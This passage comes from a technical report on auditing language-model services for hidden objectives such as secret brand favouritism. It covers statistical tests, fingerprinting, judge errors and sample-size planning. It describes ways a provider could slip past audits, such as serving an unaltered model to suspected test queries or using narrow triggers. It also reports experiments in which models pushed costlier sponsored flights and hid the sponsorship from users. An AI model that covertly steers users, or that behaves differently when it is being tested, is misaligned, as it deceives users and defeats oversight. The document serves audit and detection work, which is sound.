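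| 4-bit quantisation, Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| 8-bit quantisation, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| 8-bit quantisation, Mistral 7B | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| 8-bit quantisation, Gemma 2 9B | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The first row seems encouraging for an auditor, because a hidden system prompt is one of the easiest ways to inject an objective, but it covers only jailbreak prompts. These try to make a model abandon its safety rules and can change the tone of almost every reply. An instruction to prefer brand A wherever it fits would leave most replies to ordinary prompts unchanged, and the experiment gives no figure for an instruction that mild.

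The rank test can also miss a difference because it pools the percentiles from all prompts. Suppose the reference usually recommends brand A for half the prompts and rarely recommends it for the other half. If the target recommended brand A more often on all of them, its replies would become more typical in the first half and less typical in the second. The percentiles would fall for some prompts and rise for others, and these changes could largely cancel.

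The rank test is less easily misled by formatting. When Zhu and colleagues audited Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's hosted service, the string test reported a difference in every trial, and the rank test in only 19%. The service was dropping the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character one place to the left, so the string test's Hamming kernel compared the wrong characters. After they restored the space, the string test's rate fell to 21%.

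### Making the tests tolerate harmless changes

The missing space is one of many harmless differences that can trigger a test that compares text. The string test also produced Fang and colleagues' 29 false alarms in 30 trials. An auditor can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this lowers the test's power.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how much detection power tests lose when they must tolerate legitimate configurations. The study defined between 16 and 19 such configurations per experiment, including various temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt. It then set each test's threshold high enough to keep false alarms at or below 5% under all of them. At these thresholds, neither the string test nor the rank test had any power to detect a provider that answered a tenth of 200 requests with a different model.

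The study's own method does better. It finds the single temperature at which the whole batch of replies looks most typical of the claimed model, then counts the replies that remain highly unusual. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on all 26 endpoints that the study classed as honest. With the same 10% substitution rate and 200 requests, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings.

That works for substitution because a different model writes some replies that the claimed model would hardly ever write, but a hidden objective might not produce such replies. The reference already recommends brand A in 30% of replies, so an extra recommendation of brand A is not unusual, and the count would barely change. The adjustment for temperature is also meant to absorb shifts that affect the whole batch, such as those from a provider's default prompt, so it could also absorb the shift caused by a hidden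 instruction attached to every request.

Other methods ignore the wording of replies. Fang and colleagues' knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF) compares models' answers to obscure factual questions. For example, GPT-5.4's stored answer for the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane is 126 °C. Such questions are at the edge of a model's knowledge, between common facts, on which most models agree, and the most obscure facts, on which a model contradicts itself. On these questions, the four reference models that Fang and colleagues examined repeated their own answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

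Wang and colleagues' AgentProv instead compares which tools the models pick. A tool is an outside program that a model can call, such as one that sends email. Each of 20 prompts offers several tools that do the same job under different names, and the auditor sends each prompt 50 times to each model. A permutation test based on the MMD then compares how often the two models picked each tool. The 1,000 queries usually cost well under a dollar.

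The KBF figures in the table come from Fang and colleagues, and the other three rows come from Wang and colleagues, who used different models. In the last column, the two models being compared have the same weights, but the prompt or, for KBF, the temperature or retrieval may differ.

| Test | Different models detected | False alarms, same model | False alarms, same model in a changed set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
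| KBF | 155 of 155 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 |
| AgentProv | 630 of 630 | 0 of 36 | 1 of 15 |
| String test | 630 of 630 | 0 of 36 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank test | 630 of 630 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 15 |

The 155 KBF cases are those in which a provider would replace a model with a cheaper or similarly priced one. Another new method, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), compares the distributions of one-token answers and is less tolerant of hosting differences. According to Fang and colleagues, it placed 10 of 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model farther apart than different models.

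KBF and AgentProv are much better than the text tests at establishing which model is running, but their tolerance of added instructions is a drawback for an auditor looking for a hidden objective. A model secretly instructed to promote brand A will still give 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. When Fang and colleagues ran KBF inside coding assistants, it correctly identified the same underlying model each time, even though one assistant added roughly 30 kilobytes of its own instructions, far more than the one sentence needed to tell a model to favour a brand.

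AgentProv comes closer to the auditor's concern because some of its prompts offer a choice between tools named after rival products, such as Gmail and Outlook. If a provider steered its assistant toward one company's email service, those choices might shift, and an auditor could break down the test statistic by prompt to locate the shift. But this checks only the products named in the prompts. Wang and colleagues also audited five endpoints whose token counts suggested a hidden prompt. AgentProv accepted the four with one to seven extra tokens and rejected the one with 25.

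### What an alarm or a pass leaves open

None of these tests distinguishes a hidden objective from an ordinary change. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful answers, and the rank test detected both changes within the first pass through the data. Even KBF, the most tolerant method here, can flag a routine update. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues retested 11 official endpoints against answers they had recorded in the spring. Ten still matched, but the share of changed answers from GLM-5, made by the Chinese company Z.AI, had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, well above the threshold. The service was still the official one, and there is no sign that its developer had injected anything.

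Harmless alarms matter more when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose that 10 services in 1,000 have one, and that a test detects 9 of them. If the test also flags a third of the other 990, close to the share that Gao and colleagues flagged in 2024, it will raise 330 harmless alarms. Fewer than 3% of the 339 alarms would then come from a hidden objective. The real proportion of services with hidden objectives is unknown, but because it could be this low, an alarm from an omnibus test is a reason to investigate a service rather than accuse it.

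A pass is also weak evidence because it covers only the prompts in the test. The MMD is an average over prompts, so if one prompt in 25 is about running shoes, a shift confined to that topic contributes a twenty-fifth of what it would if every prompt were about them. If no prompt is about running shoes, the shift contributes nothing, however many replies the auditor collects. The choice of prompts can matter even for changes not aimed at a topic. In the 2024 audit, Amazon's Llama 3 8B passed with Wikipedia extracts and programming tasks but failed with general instructions.

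Fine-tuning can change a model's replies to unrelated prompts, as the programming experiment showed, but other ways of injecting an objective need not. A provider can add a hidden instruction only when the user asks about shoes, or retrieve favourable pages only for those questions. It can also answer suspected test queries with an unaltered model. Short replies also limit the tests. Zhu and colleagues cut every reply off at 30 tokens, and Gao and colleagues cut theirs off at 50 in the Wikipedia test. An assistant asked to compare running shoes may well write more than that before it names one.

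Even with the right prompts and full-length replies, an omnibus test compares every word, so variation in the other words can obscure a change in the brand name. Suppose a reply has 50 words, each of which varies independently and as much as the brand name does. The shift from 30% to 36% adds as much to the MMD as it would if the auditor compared only the brand name, but the chance variation is √50 times as large, or about seven times. An auditor who already suspects brand A can avoid most of that noise by counting only recommendations of brand A.

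## Testing for a suspected objective

An auditor who suspects that a provider is favouring brand A can run a directed test, which looks for only one named difference in the replies. The auditor writes prompts to which brand A would be a reasonable answer and sends each one to the target and the reference. The auditor then scores every reply, for example 1 if it recommends brand A and 0 otherwise, and compares the two averages. In the running example, the target averages 0.36 and the reference 0.30. The auditor will find nothing if they test for the wrong beneficiary, and if they have no suspect, they first have to search the text for one.

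### Choosing the prompts

Language models favour some brands without anyone paying for it, so a high score for brand A means little until the auditor has a reference score. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which three models chose from lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One name was real, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. A random choice would have picked the real brand 10% of the time, but the models chose it in all 670 valid trials. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports that commercial AI search engines also favour popular brands, both in what the models write from memory and in the web pages they cite.

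A prompt like the skincare one would be useless in an audit of CeraVe, because a hidden objective cannot raise the rate if the reference already recommends the brand every time. The auditor should try prompts on the reference and keep those where brand A has real competition. The auditor should then collect fresh replies from the reference for the test itself, because some of the prompts picked for their low rates in the trial run were probably low by chance.

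The prompts should also resemble what users ask. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), which examined brand preferences in 102 served models, warns that results from short questions with no personal context may not carry over to realistic use. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) suggests that describing the consumer's needs in the prompt may bring in brands that the model would otherwise leave out.

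Some prompts name rival brands. Suppose brand B also makes running shoes, and the auditor asks the model to "compare A with B" and say which is better. A model may favor whichever brand comes first, and the target may do so more than the reference does. The auditor therefore also sends "compare B with A" and averages the two results.

| | A preferred, "compare A with B" | A preferred, "compare B with A" | Average |
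|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Target that leans more toward the first brand | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Target that favours A | 65% | 55% | 60% |

In this invented example, the first prompt alone can't distinguish a preference for whichever brand is listed first from a preference for brand A. The mirrored prompt can, because only the first preference switches brands when the order is reversed. Mirroring doesn't control for brand A's quality or fame. If brand A makes the better shoe, it should win in both orders even without a hidden objective, and only the reference model can show by how much.

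### What to count in a reply

Camargo lists several ways a provider could favour a brand, and an auditor could score outputs for each one. He adds that the favouritism may persist across paraphrases, so the auditor should ask each question in several wordings.

| Score | What the auditor records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Whether brand A appears at all | A warning against brand A also counts |
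| Ranked first | Whether brand A is the top recommendation | Some replies give no ranking |
| Favourable description | Whether the reply calls brand A "reliable", "standard" or similar | Undefined when brand A is absent |
| Omitted drawbacks | How many known drawbacks of brand A the reply leaves out, compared with its rival's | Short replies omit drawbacks for every brand |

The last score needs a list of each brand's real drawbacks, written before anyone reads the replies. Otherwise, the auditor may notice only the omissions that fit the suspicion.

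If the auditor calculates the description score only from replies that mention the brand, the target can score lower than the reference even though it praises the brand more often. Suppose the reference mentions brand A in 300 of 1,000 replies and describes it favourably in 240 of them, or 80%. The target mentions it in the same 300 cases, with the same wording, and in 60 more where the shoe is a poorer fit. If 30 of those extra mentions are favourable, the target's share is 270 out of 360, or 75%. Dividing by all 1,000 replies avoids this problem, giving 24% for the reference and 27% for the target.

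The auditor should choose one main score in advance. With four independent scores, each tested at a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The problem is much worse for an auditor who tests many brands.

### An experiment with known sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured sponsored recommendations in a setting where the researchers controlled who the sponsors were. Each of 23 models played the assistant on a flight-booking website. The researchers used the system prompt to ask it to favour three sponsoring airlines, drawn at random from a list of 23 for each trial. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai and had two options with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user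 (well off or struggling).

In a second experiment, the user asked to book the cheaper, unsponsored flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored one anyway.

| Behaviour scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommends the sponsored flight | More than half the time for 18 of 23 models: 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus |
| Brings up the sponsored flight when the user has chosen another | 100% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 88% for GPT-5.1 |
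| Having brought it up, describes it more favourably | 93–97% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 0–4% for Claude 4.5 Opus |
| Having brought it up, conceals the price | 21% on average |
| Having brought it up, conceals the sponsorship | 65% on average |

In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so checking the replies for factual errors would have missed the favouritism.

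The flight trials drew sponsors at random, so every airline was sometimes a sponsor and sometimes not. A model's general tendency to recommend Emirates, for example, therefore cannot explain a high rate of sponsored recommendations. Outside auditors cannot choose who pays the provider, so they need a reference model instead. The flight trials had no such reference, because every system prompt named sponsors. An auditor who borrowed the design would add runs without the sponsorship instruction and report the difference between the two sets of runs.

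The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to well-off users (64.1% on average) than to struggling ones (48.6%). *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated the experiments on twelve models, varied the user's wealth and the website's commission separately with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. An auditor who tested only one kind of user could easily miss the favouritism or overstate it.

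The wording of the request can almost eliminate the effect. In the replication, ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but only 1.0% when the user's message also asked for a neutral table of the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one. Mirrored prompts also ask for comparisons, so they may suppress the effect too, though perhaps less because they do not name a deciding criterion such as price. An auditor should therefore combine them with open requests like "Which running shoes should I buy?"

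In all of these trials, the sponsorship came from a mild instruction in the system prompt. The rates therefore show how readily models follow a request to favour someone, but not what an objective would look like if a provider injected it by fine-tuning or changing token probabilities.

### Who or what does the scoring

If a brand has a distinctive name, software can search the replies for it. *Just Ask for a Table* did this for promotions of payday lenders and study aids. The search also counted sentences advising against a product, and the paper estimates the resulting overcount at below 2%, based on a manual check of 30 replies. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if all 30 had been counted correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

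Software can also look for advertising in general. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on an existing dataset of answers from four AI search services, including Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Language models had inserted advertisements into almost half of these answers. The researchers then made new test sets with open and covert advertisements that appealed to either reason or emotion, some of them written by newer models. Covert advertisements that gave factual reasons were usually the hardest to detect.

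| Classifier | Advertisements caught, original style | Advertisements caught, covert and factual, newer models | Advertisement-free answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels each token | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| BERT, labels each token | 98.3% | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| MiniLM, judges pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% | 1.0% |
| Random forest, looks at single sentences | 91.4% | 43.0% | 5.3% |

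The last column follows from the precision and recall that Heineking and colleagues report. Their best classifier performed very well, but every advertisement in the experiment was a passage that a model had added to a finished answer. A provider can raise brand A's rate from 30% to 36% without adding such a passage. The extra recommendations may read exactly like the ones the reference makes on merit, and a classifier that flagged them would also flag the reference's. Heineking and colleagues expected classifiers that look for self-contained segments to do worse when advertisers influence the token probabilities throughout a reply, but they did not test advertisements of that type. An auditor can still catch promotional writing by running a classifier on both models and comparing how often it flags each one, but a low flag rate does not rule out a hidden objective.

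The most flexible scorer is another language model acting as a judge. *Just Ask for a Table* had three judges grade the same 1,000 replies from the flight experiment. GPT-4o counted a sponsored recommendation in 47% of them, gpt-oss-120b in 65% and GPT-4o mini in 71%. This 24-point spread is four times the shift in the running example, so an auditor has to score the target and the reference with the same judge.

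The judges' agreement varied by question, as measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.78 to 0.84 for whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight, 0.53 to 0.64 for whether it described that flight more favourably, and 0.14 to 0.56 for whether it concealed the sponsorship. Scores for mentions are therefore much more reliable than scores for tone or omission. This is a problem because a careful provider might prefer to work through tone and omission.

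Mistakes in the scoring software can distort the results even more. In the first version of the replication, one judge had a limit of 64 tokens and used them all on reasoning. It returned no verdict, so the software recorded every reply as "unclear", and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of roughly 65%. In another case, the judge was shown the tested model's private reasoning and counted the mentions of sponsors there as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of about 96%. If the target writes out its reasoning and the reference does not, a mistake like this would affect only the target's score.

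### How scoring errors affect the comparison

Suppose the judge recognises a share s of real recommendations and wrongly counts a share f of the other replies. The rate it reports is

measured rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the reference's 30% becomes 30.5% and the target's 36% becomes 35.6%. Errors that affect both models equally shrink an existing gap, here from 6 points to 5.1, but do not create one. The auditor needs almost 40% more replies to detect the smaller gap.

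Unequal errors can. Suppose both models recommend brand A 30% of the time, but the target writes more warmly about every product, and the judge therefore mistakes 12% of its other replies for recommendations. The target's measured rate is then

0.12 + (0.90 − 0.12) × 0.30 = 0.354

which is almost 5 points above the reference's 30.5%. More replies will not help, because they only make the auditor more confident in a false difference.

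To guard against this, people should label a random sample of replies from each model without knowing which model wrote them, and the auditor should estimate s and f separately for the target and the reference. Replacing brand names with neutral labels before grading also helps, since the judge may favour some brands. It is also sensible to use two judges from different companies, as Arbabi and Kerschbaum do, although two judges can share a weakness.

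### Testing by betting

An auditor who pays for every reply would like to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but ordinary tests do not allow this. Their false-positive rate holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, and checking the p-value after every batch makes it more likely to fall below 0.05 by chance at some point. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that evaluators of paid model services often stop early because money runs out or a provider withdraws the model.

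Testing by betting solves this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that a bettor wagers against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are then evidence against the hypothesis, no matter how often the bettor checks them.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied the idea to a regulator who has certified a model and wants to know whether the provider has since changed it. The certified version is the reference and the current service is the target. Black-box access is enough, and the test proceeds as follows:

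1. The auditor sends a new prompt to both models and gives each reply a behaviour score between 0 and 1. Call the reference's score b and the target's b′.
2. The auditor computes the betting score, S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε). Here φ is a small neural network that decides how to bet, and ε is the tolerance, which is zero if the auditor permits no change at all.
3. The bettor's wealth starts at 1, and the auditor multiplies it by S after each prompt.
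4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false-positive rate, the auditor stops and reports a difference. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.
5. Otherwise, the auditor retrains φ on all the scores so far and moves on to the next prompt.

The network's outputs always stay below one half in size, so the wealth can never become negative. Each bet depends only on earlier results, so if the two models behave identically and ε is zero, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, and S averages exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false-positive rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter when the auditor stops.

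The tolerance ε allows for small changes that the auditor is willing to accept. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, and so at most exp(ε). Dividing by exp(ε) therefore keeps the average of S at or below 1, so the bettor cannot expect to profit from a difference within the tolerance.

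### The toxicity experiment

Richter and colleagues tried this on three open models, including Llama 3 8B. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning and saved ten altered versions. The prompts came from a public collection designed to provoke toxic text, and an existing toxicity classifier scored the models' behaviour. With a false-positive rate of 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect more strongly altered versions. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5% for up to 4,000 prompts.

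They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as translation and converting code to text, and the average toxicity rose each time. They chose a tolerance of ε = 0.0038 by measuring how far Llama 3's outputs shifted when only its sampling settings changed. At that tolerance, the test detected a change in all five models in every run of 4,000 prompts. At higher tolerances, the detection rate fell once ε approached a model's actual distance from the original, as it should. For one model, the test still reported a difference in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances that should have covered the change, which may be due to chance or an error in the estimated distance.

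This was a larger and more general change than a hidden preference for one brand, and the prompts were well suited to revealing it. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts do not activate. The test also depends on a good behaviour score, so it is subject to the scoring errors described above.

### Betting on brand A

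For a yes-or-no score, the auditor can use a fixed bet instead of a neural network. Suppose the auditor sends each prompt once to the target and once to the reference, and bets 13.5% of the current wealth that the target will favour brand A. The wealth is multiplied by 1.135 if only the target recommends brand A, multiplied by 0.865 if only the reference does, and unchanged if both or neither do. This is the betting score of Richter and colleagues with ε = 0 and φ(b) = −0.135 × b.

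When both models recommend brand A 30% of the time, a win and a loss each have a probability of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so the bet is fair. At 36% and 30%, the probabilities are

only the target: 0.36 × 0.70 = 0.252

only the reference: 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.192

and the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.252 × ln(1.135) + 0.192 × ln(0.865) ≈ 0.0041

per pair of replies. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that, for bets based on likelihood ratios, the expected stopping time is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by this growth rate. Since ln(20) is about 3.0, the auditor needs roughly 740 pairs, or 1,480 replies. Individual audits vary a lot around this average. About one in ten would finish within 250 pairs, half within about 560, and one in ten would need more than 1,500.

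The best fraction of wealth to bet is the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum, 0.060 / 0.444 = 0.135. Even though the target favours brand A, a bettor who staked 30% each time would lose wealth in the long run, because the logarithm of the wealth would fall on average. Auditors do not know the true rates in advance, so they must either choose a fraction for the smallest shift they care about or learn it from earlier pairs, as the neural network does. A poor choice reduces the test's power but does not raise its false-positive rate.

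Tolerating small shifts also makes the audit longer. If harmless system prompts can move brand A's rate by 2 points, the auditor may want to ignore shifts up to that size. The bettor then divides the wealth by exp(0.02 × the fraction bet) after every pair. The best fraction to bet falls to about 0.09, and the audit takes about 1,650 pairs instead of 740.

This bet can win only if the target favours brand A. To catch a provider suppressing the brand, the auditor has to run a second bet in the opposite direction. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* notes that running both bets doubles the false-positive rate, so each would need to reach 40 rather than 20 to keep the total at 5%.

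The guarantee also assumes that every pair provides new evidence. If the service stores its replies and returns the same one ten times, one lucky win counts ten times. Starting a new conversation for each prompt and varying the wording reduce this risk. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied one such method to real forecasting data that broke its assumptions, and the method raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends counting alarms on clean data before trusting the guarantee. For a brand audit, this means running the betting test on the reference model against itself, with the same prompts, judge and software, and checking that the wealth reaches 20 in no more than about one run in twenty.

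## How many queries the audit needs

An auditor has to know before starting whether to plan for hundreds of replies or hundreds of thousands, even though a betting test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The number needed depends mostly on the size of the shift and on how many of the prompts it affects.

### From a shift to a sample size

Suppose the auditor collects n replies from each model, each to a different prompt. If a model's true rate is p, the observed share of brand A recommendations varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent samples add up, so the standard error of the gap between them is

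SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

where p₁ is the reference's rate and p₂ the target's. In large samples the observed gap follows a bell curve around the true gap. If the true gap is zero, the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in one direction or the other only 5% of the time, so the auditor sets the threshold there. For 80% power, the observed gap has to cross the threshold in four audits out of five, which happens when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

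n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

and in the running example

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2304) / 0.06² ≈ 960

replies from each model, or 1,920 in all. For 90% power the auditor needs almost 1,300 per model.

The gap is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of replies needed. Detecting a shift of 3 points instead of 6 takes about 3,800 replies per model. In the brand B example, subtracting a control topic halved the unexplained rise, and detecting the remaining rise takes about 7,600 replies from each model on each topic.

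Knowing the reference rate exactly roughly halves the number of target replies. Only the target's count is then noisy, and

n = (1.96 × √0.21 + 0.84 × √0.2304)² / 0.06² ≈ 470

An auditor who runs the reference model locally can get close to this by drawing many more replies from it than from the target. With ten times as many, about 550 target replies and 5,500 reference replies are enough. This is useful if the target's provider charges per query or limits the number of queries.

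### A measured shift

The 6-point shift is invented. For a measured one, an auditor can look to a study that Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, on drug advertising and consumer AI. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the team gave 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same 33 clinical cases, with or without a real, labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. The formula gives

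n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2494) / 0.126² ≈ 236

replies per model, about a quarter of what the running example needs.

The study placed the advertisement in the prompt, immediately before the case, so it measured the effect of promotional text in the prompt. A provider who trained an objective into the weights, or wrote an explicit instruction into a hidden system prompt, could influence the answers more strongly or more weakly. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that the advertisement described the product without asking the model to recommend it, and that the model had to choose among four drugs. An open question about running shoes allows many more answers.

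The average also hides large differences between models. Jeannot reports shifts of more than 20 points for the three Gemini models, 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models tested. Detecting a rise from 35% to 55% takes fewer than 100 replies per model, while detecting a rise from 35% to 38% takes about 4,000. An auditor who planned on 236 replies per model would probably miss the smaller shifts.

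### When the objective acts on only some prompts

A provider can also apply the objective to only a share of prompts, much as the simulated providers in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* altered only a share of replies. If the objective raises brand A's rate from 30% to 36% on 1 prompt in 20 and does nothing on the rest, the overall rate rises by only 0.3 points, to 30.3%. The auditor then needs about 370,000 replies per model. An audit that would cost $20 if the objective applied to every prompt would now cost more than $7,000.

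Most of those replies are wasted because they answer prompts the objective doesn't affect. If the auditor correctly guesses which prompts it does affect and writes only that kind, the audit again needs 960 replies per model. An auditor who draws prompts at random but can sort them by topic afterwards still needs only about 19,200 replies per model, because one in 20 will be on the right topic. Both approaches can fail if the objective has a very narrow trigger.

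Dilution does much less damage when the objective makes the target produce something the reference never produces, such as a link to one particular shop. Suppose such a link appears in 6% of replies to the affected prompts. If the two models were the same, each link would be equally likely to come from either, so the chance that six links all came from the same model would be 1 in 32. The auditor has an 80% chance of seeing at least six links from the target if the expected number is 7.9, which takes 7.9 / (0.06 × q) replies from each model.

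| Share of prompts affected | Brand A rises from 30% to 36% on those prompts | A link the reference never gives appears in 6% of replies to those prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 960 replies per model | 130 replies per model |
| 1 in 2 | 3,800 | 260 |
| 1 in 5 | 23,000 | 660 |
| 1 in 20 | 370,000 | 2,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 million | 13,000 |

The middle column grows with 1/q² and the last with 1/q. Among n replies, the objective adds 0.06 × q × n recommendations of brand A, while the number that would appear anyway fluctuates by an amount proportional to √n. When q halves, n has to quadruple for the extra recommendations to stand out as clearly. The shop link doesn't appear without the objective, so the auditor only has to collect enough links, which takes twice as many replies when q halves.

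Both rules follow from a general result. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states that the number of samples needed to tell two known distributions apart is proportional, within constant factors, to 1/H², where

H² = Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²

is the squared Hellinger distance between them. If a common rate p rises by a small amount s, H² is about s² / (4p(1 − p)). If the rate rises from zero to s, H² is about s itself. Since s is proportional to q, the first case gives 1/q² and the second 1/q. That result assumes that the auditor cares equally about false alarms and misses. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, derived a formula that also covers unequal error rates, such as 1% false alarms and 10% misses.

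### What no sightings prove

If the target gives the shop link at a rate p, the chance that an auditor sees no link in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 replies, this chance is still 5% when p is 9.5%, so an auditor who sees no link in 30 replies can't rule out a rate of nearly one in ten. The rule of three gives a general approximation: after no hits in n replies, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20, which appears because 5% is 1 in 20.

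The rule also applies to the reference. If 1,000 reference replies contain no shop link, the reference may still give one in up to 0.3% of replies, the same rate that the diluted objective in the table would cause at 1 prompt in 20. The auditor should therefore draw far more replies from the reference than from the target before concluding that the reference would not produce a rare output.

### The limit on any test

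A cleverer test might need fewer replies, but only up to a point. Let R be the reference's distribution for a single reply and T the target's, and fix the false-positive rate at some value, such as 5%. Let βₙ be the smallest chance of missing the difference that any test can achieve with n independent replies from the target. The Chernoff–Stein lemma says that

(1/n) × ln βₙ → −D(R‖T) as n grows

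where D(R‖T) is the KL divergence of the reference from the target. In words, the chance of a miss shrinks exponentially with the number of replies, and the KL divergence sets the fastest possible rate. In the running example it is 0.0080, so in the long run about 290 more replies cut the chance of a miss to a tenth. If the objective acts on 1 prompt in 20, the same improvement takes about 108,000.

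The lemma assumes that the auditor knows both distributions exactly, and it describes the error rate as the number of replies grows large, so it is a poor guide to the size of a small audit. At 470 replies, exp(−470 × 0.0080) gives a miss rate of about 2%, but the test above misses the shift 20% of the time.

The figure of 0.0080 also applies only if the auditor records just whether each reply recommends A. An auditor who knew how the objective changes the rest of the wording could in principle need fewer replies.

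### The price of testing 500 brands

So far the auditor has suspected one brand. If the auditor instead tests 500 brands that nobody has paid for, each at a 5% false-positive rate, about 25 will appear to be favoured or suppressed by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001 for each brand. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%, even though brands compete and their counts are related.

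The stricter rate moves the threshold from 1.96 to 3.89 standard errors, and the requirement becomes

n = (3.89 + 0.84)² × 0.4404 / 0.06² ≈ 2,700

replies per model instead of 960. Five hundred times as many tests take less than three times as many replies, because a bell curve falls off so steeply that a small rise in the threshold removes most false alarms. Testing 5,000 brands would take about 3,400. Most of those brands would also start far below 30%, and one that went from 1% to 7% would need fewer than 500 replies per model even at the stricter threshold for 500 brands.

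The number of queries is this low only if the auditor can search the same replies for every brand. A reply about running shoes provides no evidence about headphone brands. If the 500 brands belong to 50 kinds of product, the auditor needs 2,700 replies per model for each kind, or roughly 140,000 per model in all.

### Why repeats are not new prompts

All these figures assume a different prompt for every reply. Sending one prompt 960 times would be easier, but it would give a precise rate for that prompt only.

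Models can be very consistent on a single question. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), describes a study of about 880,000 drug recommendations from five models. Several products were available for each combination of disease and active ingredient, but one product came first in 97.5% of cases on average. Repeating such a question would mostly return the same product.

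Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeats are worth on programming tasks. They ran 16 models on 99 problems, five times each under two prompt templates. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem on all five runs or failed on all five. Let ρ be the share of the variance that lies between problems rather than between runs of the same problem. R runs of each problem then carry as much information about other problems as

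R / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

runs on separate problems. The median ρ was 0.744, so five runs were worth only about 1.26. If brand recommendations behaved the same way, 960 replies to 192 prompts would count as about 240. And no number of repeats could make a prompt worth more than 1/ρ, or about 1.34, independent replies.

An auditor who ignores this and pools all the replies will be overconfident. Zhou and colleagues found that the usual margin of error from pooled runs was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only those 99 problems. Similarly, a regulator with an official list of 50 questions can repeat them as often as it likes, provided it draws conclusions only about those questions.

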